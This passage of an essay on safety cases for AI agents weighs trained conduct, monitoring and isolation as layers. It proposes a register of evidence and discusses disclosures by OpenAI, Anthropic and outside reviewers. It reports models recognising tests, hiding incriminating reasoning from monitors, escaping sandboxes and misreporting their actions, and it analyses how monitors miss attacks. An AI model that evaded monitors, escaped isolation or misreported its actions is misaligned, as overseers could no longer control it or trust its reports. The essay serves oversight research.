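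The limit can move as experiments become easier to run. An agent can be tested on three million simulated demands, which would be impractical with real emergencies at a reactor. But if the agent can tell that the simulations are not real, no number of them can settle how it will behave once it correctly believes that it could win. The operators should say which open questions more work could answer and which it could not.

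### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case connects a claim to evidence through an argument. The operators might claim that the monitor halts the agent at least 99 times in 100 when the training has failed. Their evidence might be that the monitor caught all 299 recorded failures of the training. The argument, usually the weakest part of the case, has to explain why future failures will resemble the recorded ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses that a safety case covers deployment only in "a given context", so a new context needs a new argument.

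A defeater is a specific reason a step in the case might be wrong. An attack that the monitor missed last week counts against the claim. A bug in the program that scored the tests counts against the evidence. If the operators have retrained the agent since the tests, the evidence may be accurate and the claim may even be true, but the argument from one to the other no longer holds.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study the dependability of computer systems, developed Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers write each defeater into the case beside the step it attacks. If engineers investigate a defeater and find it is right, they have to change the system or weaken the claim. If they can refute it, they keep the defeater and the refutation on file so that later reviewers can check the reasoning. If they can neither confirm nor refute it, it becomes a residual doubt. Somebody then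 has to judge how much risk these doubts carry, individually and together. If there are twenty residual doubts, each with a 1 per cent chance of invalidating the case, there is up to a 20 per cent chance that at least one of them does.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, doubt how much of a case can rest on an AI system's own good behaviour. Testing alone cannot support very high confidence, so engineers also need to understand how a critical component works inside, which they cannot yet do for a trained model. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to put simpler guards around the AI parts and, in the strictest version of their approach, to take no credit for the AI at all. They accept that some guards need AI themselves, such as one that must recognise other vehicles on a road. For the three-layer agent, the strictest version would take no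 credit for the training or for a monitor built from a language model, so the whole case would have to rest on the isolation.

The agent also makes it harder to set up a safety case in the usual way. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for, specify the environment it will work in, and usually consider only its intended use. The agent is inside that boundary, but it may also act as an opponent and look for situations the case leaves out. Long thinks that applying these methods to advanced AI quickly runs into unsolved scientific problems about how agents work.

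A safety case with unsolved problems can still be useful if it states them openly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers an agent trained by having AI systems argue against each other. Its conclusion depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, good debaters are mostly honest, the agent will not become much less honest in use, and the setting tolerates some errors. The sketch also identifies research problems that must be solved before the argument is convincing. Because the argument assumes that some errors are tolerable, it cannot by itself justify a critical try, where one error is enough to cause catastrophe.

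### What AI developers concede

OpenAI argued on 28 September 2026 that developers should have to write structured safety documents, called safety cases, before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track whether models recognise tests, to store records where nobody can alter them, and to have models from the training run attack their own sandboxes. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines do not cover the use of a finished model inside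 or outside the company. Because the guidelines are instructions for writing a safety case, they do not show that any layer works.

OpenAI had been more specific about GPT-6 Astra. *Safety overview* (2026) described alignment as the company's primary means of preventing misbehaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. It also explained that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put anything incriminating there. OpenAI was candid to admit this on the day of release.

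The same overview reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This figure deserves more caution, because a flag requires the model to misbehave and the reviewer to notice. If reviewers caught 80 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40 per cent of Astra's, the flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, so the improvement is probably real, but its size can't be inferred from the flags. Readers often give more weight to admissions against the speaker's interest. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on the forum LessWrong, ranked OpenAI's claims by how far the reviewer believed them, placing the fall in monitorability second and claims that Astra's better behaviour was good news near the bottom.

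By November OpenAI had acknowledged limits in every layer of the agent's arrangement. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that during research "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. It adds that the July attack on Hugging Face showed why nobody should rely on sandboxing alone, and that monitoring depends on how much a model reveals. As models reach more people, OpenAI relies more on alignment and product controls, which is reasonable only if the evidence for alignment has improved by then. Before each stage, staff review whether the combined protections are sufficient. They have to use judgement because nobody has measured how often the layers fail together.

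The monitor has the best evidence of the three. When a model reached the internet in September, OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is stronger evidence than the company's replay of the July attack, because the company had already studied that attack when it built these monitors.

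A training mistake raised a further doubt about monitoring. OpenAI accidentally let the programs that score models during training read the written reasoning of some recent models, which could have taught those models to hide their plans. Anthropic made the same mistake. OpenAI found no clear damage but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI handled this defeater well by disclosing the problem, investigating it, letting outsiders check the result, and acknowledging the doubt that remained.

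Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, grades its claims in words. It rates it "very unlikely" that Anthropic's models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. This rating combines four arguments, none of which reaches "very unlikely" alone. Experience with earlier models and alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how the current models were trained each make it "somewhat unlikely". Combining the arguments is legitimate to the extent that they would not all be wrong for the same reason. But Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken at least the alignment tests and the record of earlier models.

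If the models did have such hidden aims, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Reading that as a two-in-three chance gives the remaining layers a combined probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 3. Most of the reassurance about this danger therefore comes from the belief that the training worked. The report also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude may find real mistakes in the reasoning, but its approval is not independent evidence of whether Claude can be trusted.

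Outside reviewers have checked parts of Anthropic's Risk Report with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the text. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. Reviewers with that access can test whether a conclusion follows from the stated evidence, but not whether the evidence is correct.

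METR saw much more private data for the section on AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Experts can evidently agree that a risk is "low" while disagreeing about whether a warning threshold has been crossed, so a rating of "low" needs a probability or at least a list of the observations that would change it.

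Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests that somebody built, so the comparison may mean little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recommends using several safeguards together but likewise acknowledges that evidence of how well they work in practice is limited.

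Good safety cases also take time. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 that took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The report was 60 pages long and covered nine representative routes to catastrophe. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra the month after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a safety case that took six months would describe a model the company had already replaced.

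### A register for the three layers

A shorter document can show the gaps while the full case is still in progress. The operators could keep a register with one entry for each layer and update it whenever the evidence changes. The register might look like this.

| | Trained conduct | Monitor | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent does harm on at most 1 in 100 occasions when it could | The monitor halts the agent at least 99 times in 100 when the training has failed | An agent that gets past the monitor cannot reach an outside network |
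| Strongest evidence | 299 tempting tasks without a harmful action | The monitor caught 40 of 50 planted attacks | Engineers inspected the site and found no cable or radio link |
| Conditions tested | Office tasks with the current model | Attacks that staff wrote and the current model carried out | A normal working day, with no agent trying to leave |
| Tightest bound supported | None | Misses at most 1 in 3 attacks like these | None |
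| Dependence on other layers | The agent and the monitor come from the same family of models | It shares the agent's gaps in training data | One administrator can switch off the monitor and connect the network |
| Known defeaters | The agent can tell nine tests in ten from real work | Staff can plant only attacks they can imagine | Staff carry drives in and out for updates |
| What would change the entry | Tests that the agent cannot recognise, or any retraining | Attacks by an outside team, or a new agent | Varied escape attempts by the newest model, or a new connection |

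The entry for trained conduct lists 299 clean tests but no bound on the failure rate, because the agent can recognise most of the tests and may have behaved well for that reason. The monitor's entry lists a claim that it catches 99 attacks in 100, but it missed 10 in 50, so the operators have to weaken that claim now. The isolation has only passed verification, and no agent has tried to escape it.

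Operators should calculate the risk as if an untested layer always fails. Multiplying failure probabilities of 1 for the training, 1/3 for the monitor and 1 for the isolation gives a joint failure on at most 1 in 3 occasions for harm. The operators' target was one in a million, and even the 1 in 3 bound assumes that real attacks will resemble the planted ones.

An engineer could fairly object that giving no credit to a network with no outside link is absurdly pessimistic, because everyone expects it to stop nearly all escapes. She can record that expectation, with her name and reasons, on a separate line for judgements. The operators may use it in their decisions, after allowing for the chance that her argument is flawed. They should not multiply it with the measured figures, because a reader could not then tell which part of the answer came from tests. A layer without credit may still be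 valuable, so it would be foolish to remove the isolation because it has no number.

The rule also gives the operators a reason to test. If the newest model makes 29 varied escape attempts from beyond the monitor and all of them fail, the operators can report a bound of 1 in 10 for the isolation, and the joint figure improves to 1 in 30. With 299 failed attempts, the joint figure improves to 1 in 300. Confidence in the joint figure is a little lower than in the bound for either layer alone, because the chances that each bound is wrong add up. If an attempt succeeds, the operators learn that the model can escape the isolation, which is much more important than a better bound.

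Published evidence looks weak when reported in this format. By the zero-failure rule, catching a single breach supports only the claim that a monitor misses fewer than 95 breaches in 100. OpenAI's detection in September does not quite support even that, because the company might not have known about the breach if the monitor had missed it. A useful entry would need to count all attempts, including planted ones that the monitor missed.

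### What should follow from an admission

Admitting that a layer has not been validated protects people only if someone acts differently as a result. BAE Systems had marked many of the Nimrod's hazards as open, and the aircraft kept flying. The operators of an agent could run it less often, give it new powers in reversible steps, agree on when to stop, prepare for a failure, or decide not to run it.

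Running the agent less often is a good response to ordinary harm, since halving the number of demands about halves the harm. It hardly helps if one failure would be final and the best supported bound on the chance of failure is 1 in 3 per demand. To keep the total risk below 1 in a million under that bound, the operators could not allow even one demand. They would instead have to limit what the agent can do, for example by using a weaker model or giving it only tasks in which no available action could lead to irreversible harm.

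Reversible steps work on the same principle. The operators might first let the agent write programs but not run them, then run them on invented data, and only later touch real systems. Withdrawing a permission does not undo everything that happened while it was in force. If the agent copies itself to a stranger's computer, switching off the original does not delete the copy. A step counts as reversible only if the operators would notice a problem and act before the damage became permanent.

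Stop conditions must be written down before the work begins, when nobody yet has a result to protect. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes how capability thresholds can serve this purpose if the developer promises to delay a model until the required protections are ready. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each capability threshold. OpenAI would make the ability to monitor models the main test at the first threshold, but it did not specify who would enforce that test. It would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders cannot verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published.

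The numbers in a stop condition should be based on the failure rate the operators claim. Suppose they claim that the training and the monitor fail together once in 10,000 demands. At a thousand demands a day, that means one joint failure every ten days on average. If the rule is to stop after four joint failures in ten days, and the claim is true, chance alone will trigger it in about 2 per cent of ten-day periods, or roughly once in 17 months. If the true rate is ten times the claimed rate, the rule has a 99 per cent chance of triggering within the first ten days.

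That rule would suit an agent with a well-tested third layer. But the register lists no bound for the isolation, and each of these events leaves only the isolation between the agent and the outside world. The operators should therefore stop after the first event. If that would mean stopping every ten days, the agent is not ready to run.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI's guidelines would let each of several senior managers veto a training run, and would automatically pause a run if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. Giving each manager a veto is sensible because one worried manager can then stop a run, but it is less useful if all of them read the same optimistic document.

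Restarting AI agents after an escape needs a separate test. In October 2026, three American agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents escape their controls. Before restarting the agents, operators should check that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Those checks only verify the layers, which could all work and still miss the next escape. The agencies also advise operators to attack the controls before using them, which comes closer to validation, and to resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

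Downer has urged governments to plan for reactor accidents that officials have calculated to be nearly impossible. Confidence in those calculations discourages people from preparing evacuations, medical care and money for victims, which would help even if nobody ever learned the true probability of a meltdown. The agent's operators can prepare similarly by agreeing beforehand whom to warn, which networks to disconnect and how to keep vital services running without those networks. Such plans help with serious failures that people survive, but are of little use against a failure that kills everyone. An untested plan could also become a fantasy document. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise think that resilience cannot be applied directly to existential risks, but they suggest using its methods for early warning.

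Sometimes a developer should not proceed. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In August, OpenAI had also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. These decisions show that a developer can stop, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop when it had a great deal to lose, because Altman described the shelving as a normal product decision about a model that would not have served users well.

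Weinberg's argument implies that engineers should not decide alone whether to accept the remaining risk on behalf of everyone who would bear it. They can report that the isolation has no bound and that 299 attempts would give it one, but the decision belongs to the public and its governments.

### The case against candour

Publishing a register of weaknesses may help attackers, possibly including the agent itself, which could find the register in its training data. The operators can reduce this danger by publishing the columns for the claim, the bound and the date of the last test, and showing the exact defeaters only to reviewers who have agreed to keep them secret. An attacker learns very little from reading that nobody has tested the isolation against the current model, but if he reads that the monitor misses attacks hidden in compressed files, he knows where to start.

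When evidence is kept secret, readers have to trust the reviewers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a different concern from helping attackers. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

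OpenAI's agreements with its outside assessors contain similar limits. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. None of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety rules, the sort of check QinetiQ failed to make for the Nimrod.

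Technical proof could replace some of this trust. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, notes that outsiders cannot confirm that the system a company tested is the one it released, or that a published test record is complete. Software publishers solve a similar problem by giving each component a digital fingerprint that anyone can compare. A fingerprint would stop a company from testing one model and selling another, but it would not show that the test was any good.

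Candid reporting can also hurt the companies and employees who do it. A company that looks harder for failures will find more, so its reports will look worse than those of a rival that never looked. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned because he thought AI companies were not nearly careful enough, as thezvi reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

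A common register would remove part of the penalty for admitting that a layer is untested, if every developer had to fill in the same entries and readers treated a blank as an untested layer. A developer that left an entry blank would then get no more credit than one that honestly wrote "none". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, and it could require this format. Regulators would have to support the rule by being more lenient about failures that companies report than about failures they hide.

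The most serious objection to disclosure is that a company can publish its doubts, be praised for its honesty, and treat that as permission to continue. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar complaint. OpenAI's rules require it to halt development of a model with critical cyber capabilities until it has specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical standard". The post calls this requirement circular because OpenAI never published the standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met it or only declared that it had.

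Commitments can also weaken when they become hard to keep. Anthropic's current policy no longer includes its earlier promise to slow or stop unilaterally if it cannot give adequate assurance about risk. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, because a rule written years ahead may require the wrong action, and if a careful developer stops alone, careless ones may take the lead. But a developer that can change the rule whenever it applies has only predicted what it will do, not committed to doing it.

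The operators could guard against this by giving every entry in the register an expiry date and a default outcome. If the isolation had no bound after 90 days, the agent would lose permission to run, and somebody outside the project would have to sign a public statement of reasons before it could restart.
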